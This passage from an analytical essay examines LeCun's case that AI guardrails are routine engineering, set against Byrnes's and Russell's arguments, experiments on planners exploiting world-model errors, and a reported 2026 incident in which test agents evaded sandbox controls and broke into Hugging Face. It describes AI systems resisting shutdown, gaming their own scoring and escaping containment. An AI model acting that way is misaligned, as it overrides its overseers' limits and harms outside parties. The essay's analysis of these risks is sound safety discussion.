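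In July 2025, LeCun said that designing guardrails that prevent dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. In his 2023 slides, he said that people would solve alignment by trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes (closed environments where mistakes can't cause damage outside). He added that people already have experience, through "law making", designing objectives for humans and for superhuman entities, by which he presumably meant companies and other institutions.

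The comparison with law is reasonable up to a point. Laws influence behavior by penalizing certain acts, without prescribing everything else people do. But legislatures amend laws when someone finds a loophole, whereas LeCun wants intrinsic costs that nobody can modify, so engineers would have to find most of the loopholes during testing.

In the 2025 talk, LeCun said the chance that an AI system will do something dangerous to at least some people is about the same as the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. He based this on the argument that engineers had spent decades making aircraft reliable and would do the same for AI, not on a measurement of the risk. He also expected progress to be gradual, with machines as intelligent as a rat or a cat before any that match humans, which would give engineers time to learn.

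In an interview with LeCun, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, pointed out that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass careful tests and get government approval. He said chatbots don't have to, because the risk of major harm from them is small.

In that reply, LeCun accepts that an outside body should check AI products when a failure could hurt people, and he exempts chatbots because he thinks they aren't dangerous enough. If he came to believe that a frontier model could cause mass casualties, his aircraft comparison would support testing it before release and having outsiders check the results. SB 1047 required both, although it left most of the testing to the developer, and LeCun could still object to how the bill implemented these requirements.

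### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have built and tested parts of the design. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to control robot arms. When they gave it an image of the goal, it predicted the results of possible movements and chose the ones that would bring the arm closest to that goal. The arms could pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from the training recordings.

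These experiments are evidence for the planning part of LeCun's proposal. But the system minimised only a task cost, the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. It had no term for injury, obedience or empathy, so the experiments do not show whether such guardrails would work. When Thompson asked LeCun a month later why he was confident about safety, LeCun described the architecture and the history of aircraft engineering but cited no experiment on guardrails.

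A direct test would give the robot a reason to break its guardrail. Researchers could make the direct path in the coffee example more and more attractive, put people in positions missing from the world model's training data, and count how often the robot chose a harmful plan. They could also let the configurator change the weights, since the configurator is the part most likely to weaken a guardrail without removing it. Even if the guardrails worked in simple rooms, they might not work in a system that predicts events better than its designers can.

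LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop these ideas at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company where he is executive chairman. According to the Observer, it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. The company plans to use world models in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, and its first partner is Nabla, a health AI company. In June, LeCun said human-level AI would not arrive the following year.

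LeCun now has a financial interest in the view that LLMs are the wrong path, although he already held it in 2022. He complains that much of Silicon Valley is convinced that scaling up LLMs will produce human-like intelligence. If a company there builds a dangerously capable LLM first, AMI Labs' guardrails will not restrain it, even if AMI Labs succeeds in building its own systems. By LeCun's own account, fine-tuning will not be enough to control it either.

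## Whether hard-coded guardrails would hold

LeCun's comparison with aircraft implies that making AI safe is routine engineering, which takes years but doesn't depend on a discovery that might never come. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disputed this in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, and he thinks LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI, but only after someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the system that holds the guardrails. LeCun's paper has only a few sentences on that question.

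### Drives that work against control

Byrnes begins with three drives that LeCun suggested for the intrinsic cost: hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. Suppose a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, and it predicts that its owner may not recharge it. Plans that secure power, such as charming the owner or finding a charger it can use without permission, then have a lower cost. A robot that avoids pain or seeks novelty has similar reasons to want control over its situation. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

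Byrnes thinks removing the three drives would not be enough. The system may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals create the same incentives, since an AI that wants to design a better solar cell can't do so once someone switches it off. He also thinks treating the AI well would not be enough, because sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and they may repay kindness only as long as it benefits them.

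How much this matters depends on how far ahead the system plans. A robot that predicts only the next ten seconds will not find a plan that involves winning over its owner. But LeCun wants systems that can plan a trip from New York to Paris, and a system that could predict people's reactions over several days might find such plans. A guardrail against disobedience would then have to outweigh the benefit of disobeying. Byrnes compares this with people, who have selfish and kind motives and do not always act on the kind ones.

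### A frozen score for human wellbeing

Byrnes also argues that nobody knows how to write the guardrail for kindness, a cost that would make this kind of AI care about people. He takes human kindness as evidence that such a cost is probably possible. In a comment below his post, he guessed that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but said nobody knows what those lines are.

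LeCun's paper does not say how to build the social drives it suggests, such as a dislike of human pain. To have something definite to examine, Byrnes guessed at a method:

1. The developers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10. The raters judge whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are joyful, whether anyone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain.
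2. The developers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot.
3. They train a neural network to predict this score for any frame.
4. They freeze the network, which he calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

An AI could get excellent scores from this network by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips so that they deliriously thanked it. Byrnes uses this example to argue that the network could reproduce the raters' scores perfectly and still approve of something appalling, because the questions leave out so much of what people care about. He does not predict that an AI would actually treat people this way.

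The network could also get the scores wrong, because it learned from ordinary scenes and would have to score scenes unlike any the raters saw. The critic, which forecasts future costs, would have the same difficulty with plans unlike anything the system had tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with the lowest predicted cost, including those whose cost is low only by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own films and discovers that certain textures produce abnormally high scores. Researchers call inputs that fool a network this way adversarial examples. Attackers usually make them, but here the AI would make inputs that fool its own scoring network.

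One commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal description of a scene as input, not the raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the network's errors on unfamiliar scenes, but asked how the guardrail could stay fixed if those descriptions keep changing as the world model learns. The robot learns less if the engineers freeze the descriptions too, and the guardrail is no longer immutable if they retrain it to match the new descriptions.

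### What happens when the planner searches harder

Searching for the best plan also selects for errors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the system scores each plan by its true value plus an error, and the planner picks the plan with the highest score. The true values and errors are independent of each other, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

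A plan can score highly because it is good or because its error is large, and usually both are true of the winner. Value and error vary by the same amount, so each contributes half of the winner's score on average. The best score among 10 plans averages 2.2, so the winner's error averages 1.1, even though the average error across all plans is zero. Among a million plans, the winner's error averages 3.4.

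| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average error | Winner's average true value | True value with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

In the normal case, a longer search still finds better plans. The winning plan is only half as good as its score suggests, but its true value and its error grow at the same rate as the search lengthens.

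The last column differs only in assuming that one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring that adds between 100 and 1,000 to its score. Ten plans will almost never include one of these. A million plans will include about 100, and the highest-scoring plan will nearly always be the one that gains most from the flaw. Its true value hardly affects whether it wins, so on average it is barely better than a plan picked at random.

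Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered plans that score above some threshold, where the errors in the scores are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning they take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution allows, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of these plans falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, the average true value of these plans keeps rising for as long as better plans exist.

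Nobody has measured the errors of the guardrails LeCun proposes, because nobody has built them. But Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the networks that score an LLM's answers during fine-tuning. The scores mostly seemed light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too, although one test was ambiguous. They warned that errors are probably not independent of true value in practice and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

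Designers could cap the score to rule out enormous errors, but a cap does not help with the heroin example. If the people on drips already score 10 out of 10, a genuinely happy household cannot score higher, so the planner has no reason to prefer it.

Hard constraints have a similar weakness. Suppose one plan in ten is a harmful shortcut that is faster than any safe plan, and a guardrail rejects 99.9 percent of these shortcuts. If the planner considers 10 plans, the chance that a harmful one gets through is about 1 in 1,000. If it considers a million, about 100 harmful plans get through, and the planner picks one of them because it chooses the fastest plan available. A guardrail that seems very reliable when engineers test it on randomly chosen plans can therefore fail almost every time a powerful planner searches through many plans.

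### Experiments on planners that exploit errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that longer searches can make real planners worse. They tested released world models, including LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-authored. In a simulated task called Wall, an agent had to go through a door into another room. The planner tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores, generated more like them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers also ran its current plan in the simulator to see what would really happen.

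The success rate reached 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. When the researchers extended the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28 percent. In 7 of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other 6, the figure was at most 8 percent.

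The predicted cost was almost useless for telling which plans would fail, and on Wall it did about as well as a coin toss. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. It made no difference in a task where a robot arm moved a cube, because nearly all the actions were already within that range. The planner had combined ordinary movements into a sequence that the world model predicted wrongly, and guardrails that check one action at a time might miss this kind of failure.

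In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner closer to LeCun's proposal. It planned at three levels and used gradients to adjust its plans gradually, the method LeCun prefers. The planner had to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Across 720 starting points, the first 10 adjustments reduced the average distance to the target from 25.3 to 23.0, measured in the model's own terms, but after 90 adjustments the average was 23.4. The model's underestimate of this distance nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

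The same world model was better at judging plans that resembled its training data. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded sequences of actions, it picked the best one 27 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. When they gave it eight plans optimised by the gradient search, it picked the best one 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They got better results by training a separate network to propose plausible plans and having the world model choose among them. This suggests that designers can make planning more reliable by searching less aggressively, but a planner that stays close to familiar behaviour may miss new solutions.

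LeCun co-authored *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which found that gradient planners exploit a world model's mistakes. In PointMaze, a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the real distance did not. A sampling method showed practically no such gap. Tian and colleagues later confirmed this for PointMaze, where the same sampling method lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. But on Wall, with the same type of world model, it lost more than half, so its reliability on one task was weak evidence of its reliability on the other.

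As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues looked for small changes to the training examples that made the world model's predictions worse, then trained the model on the changed examples. Gradient planning then matched or beat the sampling method in a tenth of the time. Their work shows that LeCun's collaborators take the exploitation of errors seriously and have made progress on it.

These results apply directly to the planning part of LeCun's design, which has to search through the predictions of a learned world model. They are weaker evidence about the guardrails, because the planners' only objective was to reach a goal, and their mistakes made them fail at the task, not hurt anyone. Underestimating injury would lead a planner to choose a harmful plan only if that plan otherwise scored well. The tasks were also small simulations, and a better world model would make fewer mistakes. But a better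 model would probably be paired with a more powerful planner, which would be better at finding the mistakes that remained.

### Can extra modules fix it?

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to repair the design. It proposes an Altruism Controller, a module that tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from gaining power or resources. Saving battery power should normally dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, but the happiness of the people around it should dominate when it plans its day. If the balance looks unusual, the controller makes the system plan again at a higher level. The paper also suggests adding critics that would check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other subjects.

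The controller might catch the robot that schemes to keep its battery charged. It would probably miss the heroin example, because that plan's appeal comes almost entirely from the terms for human joy and praise. The controller measures the balance between the scores and cannot detect that the scores are wrong.

The extra critics could help with that, but only if someone can build them. A commenter told Leventov that he had no idea what code to write for them, even if they had to satisfy only one person. Leventov conceded that his changes offered no ironclad guarantee, and noted that other practical approaches to alignment don't either. He thought the design could work but would need an enormous amount of new science. His reply lists reasonable things to try, but it does not support the claim that the work is routine.

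### Can engineers fix it as they go?

LeCun's own answer is trial and error, as with aircraft. The Wall experiment supports him to some extent. Tian and colleagues traced the failures to an error in the training data, in which the recorded positions moved only half as far as the images showed. Correcting the error raised the success rate from 39 to 82 percent. They also devised a check that estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. The check raised the success rate to 76 percent without correcting the data.

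Those engineers could run every plan in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction, and a failure there did no harm. This kind of testing will find many faults in a robot that carries coffee. It is less reassuring for a system that can tell when people are testing it, or whose first serious failure is a catastrophe. Byrnes worries about an AI that cooperates only as a means to an end, because it could pass every test and then stop cooperating when its situation changed.

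He therefore argues that researchers should stop other work on the architecture until they know how to make it care about people. That goes too far for current versions, which are far too limited to take over anything. Researchers also needed working world models to discover how planners exploit them. His argument is stronger for systems that plan as well as people, because developers might learn to build those before they know what to put in the intrinsic cost.

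LeCun would also rely on several layers of protection, including sandbox tests and guardrails at each level of planning. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 1 percent of harmful plans would together miss one in a million. If all three rely on the same mistaken prediction, they may miss the same plans, and together they could still miss close to 1 percent. It therefore matters what information each check uses. The check that did no better than a coin toss on Wall judged a plan by the prediction the planner had already optimised. Tian's check did better because it compared that prediction with the planned actions.

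### Where hard constraints already work

Engineers have long used safety filters, which check each action before a machine carries it out. A coffee robot's filter might let it move forward only if it could still stop in time to avoid a person, and otherwise make it brake. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains the logic. If the robot starts in a state where its backup behaviour would keep it safe, and takes only actions that lead to another such state, it never enters a state from which it cannot recover. This can be proved, and it holds however clever the planner is or however bad its goals are.

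The proof assumes that the filter can tell which states are recoverable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy write in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) that earlier methods typically relied on known mechanics and simple definitions of safety, or on runs in a simulator. LeCun wants robots that learn how the world works from video, so their filters would have to rely on learned predictions. In Seo and colleagues' example, a simulated car has to avoid two areas, but its world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. In the model's prediction of the car driving into that area, the car suddenly reappeared somewhere safe.

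Seo and colleagues responded by training several networks to make the same prediction and treating strong disagreement between them as a danger. In their tests, which included a robot arm playing Jenga, this helped the filter avoid failures that weren't in the training data. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will struggle to learn or invent anything. Byrnes had anticipated this problem in 2023, writing that penalizing an AI for straying from familiar situations was promising but that the obvious versions would cripple its ability to do research.

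Engineers can also put a statistical limit on a learned filter's mistakes. In the method Mootz and colleagues used, engineers collect dangerous actions that the filter did not train on and record the danger score it gives each one. With 999 such actions, they can set the filter to refuse anything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them. The chance that it accepts a new dangerous action is then at most 1 percent. This limit holds even for a poor filter, though a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions.

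The guarantee applies only if the new dangerous actions come from the same distribution as the ones the engineers collected. A planner that searches for actions with low danger scores breaks that condition, as in the example of the harmful shortcuts. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the score out of the planner's calculations, but LeCun's design makes the guardrails part of what the planner optimises.

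Guardrails have been shown to work on robots with well-understood mechanics and limits that a sensor can measure, so "routine" is accurate for them. Learned guardrails are still being researched, with real progress in 2025 and 2026. Submission and empathy in a system that plans better than its designers remain a hope, because nobody has written objective functions for them, let alone tested those functions against a strong planner. LeCun's low estimate of the risk from the advanced systems he wants to build depends on that hope.

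## LeCun's other reasons for dismissing catastrophic risk

LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years before he published his design, and guardrails are only one of his reasons. He also argues that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, and that dangerous failures are engineering mistakes that competent people can prevent.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

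In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and reproduce. They added that AI systems never went through natural selection, so these systems have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

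The article supports this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This argument is a good answer to the films they mention, in which a machine becomes intelligent and therefore wants to survive and rule. But it doesn't address what an intelligent system will do when people get in the way of a goal they gave it.

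Zador and LeCun wrote that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized", and they considered that more worrying than an accidental takeover. In the earlier formula, their argument lowers m, the chance of catastrophe through loss of control, but does not change u, the misuse term.

### Russell's coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with a small mathematical example. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

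To see why, let R be the reward for the coffee, p the chance that the human stops the robot, and k the cost to the robot of pressing the button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is (1 − p) × R. If it presses the button, it gets R − k. Pressing is therefore better whenever:

p × R > k

In Russell's example, the penalty for harming a person, k, is zero, so any chance of interruption is enough to make the robot press the button. LeCun's main answer was that designers would raise k. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguard terms. Suppose the robot's reward, R, is 100 and the chance of interruption, p, is 1 percent, so that pressing the button gains it 1 point. A penalty of 5 then keeps it from pressing. If p rises to 10 percent, the gain is 10 points and the same penalty is too small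 to stop it.

Russell and LeCun are both right about this example. A robot can have a reason to disable people without any drive to dominate, and a large enough penalty removes that reason. The hard part is deciding what the penalty should cover. Zador, who was defending LeCun's side, pointed out that an all-powerful robot would have other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people would not prevent that, and Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Designers could add a penalty for force fields, but they would have to anticipate every other method too. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into the objective.

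LeCun also said that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This argument works for errands, but not for an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which was the example that began the discussion.

LeCun also said that people could add new terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Changing the objective also gets harder if the system can plan, because a robot that expects its owners to change its goal has the same kind of reason to resist them as one that expects them to switch it off. LeCun's 2022 design also rules out part of this remedy, because its intrinsic cost is immutable.

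LeCun's remaining answers were about stopping a machine that has already gone wrong. He said that it would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win every time if the two had similar computing resources. These answers could hold even if alignment were very hard, because they concern the chance that misalignment leads to mass harm. But his only support for "every time" was his claim that specialised machines always beat general ones. The defending machine would also have to be well aligned and already running before the attack.

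Bengio, effectively the moderator, said the disagreement came down to whether people could handle misaligned values. He thought it was reasonable, but not certain, to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. If failure meant everyone's death, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean about 8 million expected deaths.

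The argument about dominance therefore depends on alignment being fairly easy. An AI with no built-in drive for power could still have reasons to seek power to achieve its other goals, and it is safe only if its designers deal with those reasons too. LeCun agreed in the thread that designing good objectives is hard, but he expected controlling machines to be "much, much easier" than controlling people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

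Neither side said how likely the dangerous behaviour was. TurnTrout complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that they should have debated how likely it was that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it, given the goals the system might have. Russell's example shows only that seeking power can be optimal. Zador thought killing everyone would almost never be the best plan, but he had no calculation to support this, and a robot can do great harm with a much less drastic plan.

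### "How difficult the next steps in AI will be"

LeCun gave a different reason when he attacked the supporters of SB 1047. In September 2024, Hinton endorsed the AI company employees' letter to Newsom in favour of the bill. The next day, according to VentureBeat, LeCun posted on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and their "wild overestimates of their employer's lead" and of how fast they could make progress.

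Everything on that list is about capability and the speed of progress. LeCun did not say that the systems would be easy to control, and his post is consistent with believing that alignment is hopeless.

In The Asia Business Daily's interview that month, *'AI 4dae Cheonwang' Yan LeCun*, LeCun said human-level AI would come through steady progress and "could take 20 years or more". He thinks fluent language makes people expect it sooner. In 2023, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that using ChatGPT perhaps gave people the impression that human-level intelligence was closer. In April 2026, he still said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*.

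LeCun has compared AI safety rules to rules for jet airliners written before anyone had built one. The comparison has some force, because officials in the 1920s could not have written useful safety rules for jets without knowing how jets would work or fail. Likewise, if another design replaces LLMs, thresholds based on the cost of training LLMs may apply to the wrong systems.

But the bill mainly required tests of models that companies were about to train or release. This is closer to inspecting each new, larger aircraft than to writing rules for one nobody has designed. Opponents can still argue that the tests cost too much or look for the wrong faults, but the fact that future kinds of AI don't exist yet is not a reason to oppose testing current models.

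The comparison also implies that AI becomes dangerous only when it reaches human-level intelligence, but none of the critical harms in the bill requires that. A model that could not load a dishwasher might still help someone break into a power station's control system.

### What LLMs could do by 2026

LeCun's claims about LLMs have become narrower as the systems have improved. In July 2025, he said they lacked four essential abilities, which Digital Watch lists as understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He also said they use a fixed amount of computation for every response. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he called them useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

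In Seoul that October, he said that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences, while most real-world events are much harder to predict. His evidence, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), is that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice.

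The claim about the physical world has held up best. The claims about reasoning and planning look weaker, since it is hard to see how a system could excel at mathematics without some form of reasoning. The point about fixed computation is also much weaker now, because models that write out their reasoning before they answer can use more computation on harder questions.

LeCun can reply, as he told Manyika, that the newer systems are no longer pure LLMs. He may be right, but that reply defends his theory about LLMs while weakening his argument against the bill. SB 1047 set its thresholds by the cost of training, and a company could not escape them by adding tools to its model, so an argument about the bill has to consider what the whole system can do.

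LeCun's narrower claim also leaves out coding, the skill most relevant to cyberattacks, which are one of the bill's critical harms. Cyberattacks consist largely of finding and exploiting software faults. If LLMs are already superhuman at some coding, their ignorance of the physical world is little reassurance about what they could do to a computer network.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

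OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

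*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview, reported that LeCun was also unconcerned about the recent incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had also held OpenAI's management responsible.

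There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

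The agents' reported motives also fit what LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019, because none suggests a drive to dominate. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Early accounts said the agents wanted the answers to their test, but METR later found that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test's scoring program worked.

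Russell could cite the same facts, however. The agents attacked another company because breaking in was useful for their task, and they did not have to want power to do so.

OpenAI rejects the claim that the agents did exactly what it had asked. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The behaviour had emerged in May, more than two months before the break-in.

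This disagreement is partly about words. Alignment means respecting the limits that designers intend as well as following orders. An agent that is told to do well on a test and attacks an outside company to do better is in one sense following orders, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. LeCun's description fits a system with an objective and no effective guardrail, which is the kind of system he has warned against.

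Leaky sandboxes let the agents get out, but they don't explain why the agents tried. A better sandbox would have stopped this attack, but the agents would have been just as willing to attempt another one. That matters because companies sell agents to do work outside sandboxes, with access to real accounts and networks. OpenAI therefore plans to change how it trains and audits models, as well as strengthen security.

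It's not yet clear how deep the problem goes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. The first investigation could not settle this because OpenAI limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and the behaviour was already two months old by then. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since OpenAI may prefer to blame a hard scientific problem rather than negligence, and LeCun's company is promoting an alternative to LLMs.

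One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. LeCun sees the incident as bad engineering. They could both be right, since a preventable accident can still be a warning about the people who failed to prevent it.

LeCun's criticism of OpenAI also weakens an argument he made in 2019, when he compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He can no longer assume that nobody would be so careless, because by his own account a leading AI company has run powerful agents with very bad safeguards. He could still answer that companies will take more care with more dangerous systems and will learn from accidents, as aircraft makers did when early jetliners lost their wings. That answer is plausible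 if the early accidents are small, and the one at OpenAI fell far short of a catastrophe.

Preventable failures can still justify regulation. Inspectors check restaurant kitchens because food poisoning is preventable and some owners don't take precautions. If AI companies understand security as poorly as LeCun says, a law that makes them write safety protocols, submit to audits and report incidents might do more good than it would in a competent industry. In the earlier formula, his diagnosis raises f, the share of harm that the bill averts. He could still favour ordinary liability over a new law. He told Forlini that he worried more about regulatory capture than about extinction, which *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) also reported.

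### Uncontrollable but weak

LeCun has called LLMs uncontrollable, yet he opposes rules that would apply mainly to them. These positions are consistent because risk depends on both how capable a system is and how well people can control it.

| System | Capable of catastrophe? | Controllable? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, as LeCun sees them | no | not reliably | low |
| Objective-driven AI, as he expects it to be | eventually | yes | low |
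| LLMs, if he is wrong about their limits | yes | not reliably | high |

LeCun holds the position in the first two rows. The third row combines his criticism of LLMs with his opponents' view of how capable LLMs are. That combination is more pessimistic than what many supporters of the bill believe, since some of them think developers can make LLMs reasonably safe.

LeCun's case against SB 1047 therefore has to depend on the premise that LLMs are weak. In the invented example from earlier, c, the chance that the covered models become dangerously capable, was 0.5, and the bill's benefit was $1 billion. If c is 0.05, the benefit falls to $0.1 billion, which is less than any of the three costs. Even if alignment is much harder than the example assumed, so that m is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the benefit reaches only $0.3 billion, which equals the lowest cost and is well below the other two. Someone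 who shares LeCun's view of LLMs can thus reject the bill while thinking that LLMs are very hard to align.

LeCun's confidence in objective-driven AI adds little to this argument. If human-level AI is 20 years away, a law passed in 2024 would have applied mostly to LLMs in its early years, and the legislature could have amended it before their successors arrived. The guardrails in objective-driven AI matter for whether AI will be safe in the long run, and so for whether he would support a law later.

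However, even if LLMs never match human intelligence, a low c is justified only if they remain too weak to cause the harms in the bill, including through misuse, and the 2019 article includes a prediction that people would turn AI into a weapon. In the Hugging Face incident, LLM agents carried out a coordinated attack on a real company that nobody had told them to attack. This doesn't prove that they can do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, but it makes a c near zero harder to defend for cyberattacks than it was in 2024. The incident provides little evidence about biological weapons, where an attacker also needs laboratory skills.

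LeCun has recently sounded more confident about controlling LLMs. In the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he says that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that fine-tuning always misses a long tail of unusual prompts. He may mean that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rare, which is good enough when a single bad answer does little damage. But if one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, making such answers rare would not be enough, and LeCun would need either to withdraw his criticism of fine-tuning or to accept that LLMs need some other protection.

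## Andrew Ng's estimate of one in ten million

LeCun offered no calculation to support his comparison between AI and jetliners, but Ng has given a numerical estimate of the risk. In December 2023, Ng took part in a Senate forum on the risks of AI. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he put the chance that a rogue AI wipes out humanity in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 million.

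He used a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks a hard question into easier parts. It lists the steps that a catastrophe requires, gives each a probability and multiplies them:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. In Ng's example, someone asks it to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that killing everyone is the best way. He put this at less than 0.1 percent.
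2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice the rogue one and stop it. He put this at less than 1 percent.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. He put this at less than 1 percent too.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. Ng wrote that, at that rate, we should expect one extinction from this cause in about a billion years.

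Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said it was meant to illustrate the method, so its three inputs are rough guesses. He said some of its assumptions were debatable, such as that the rogue system would be one of the best in the world, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless.

### How much of the estimate concerns alignment

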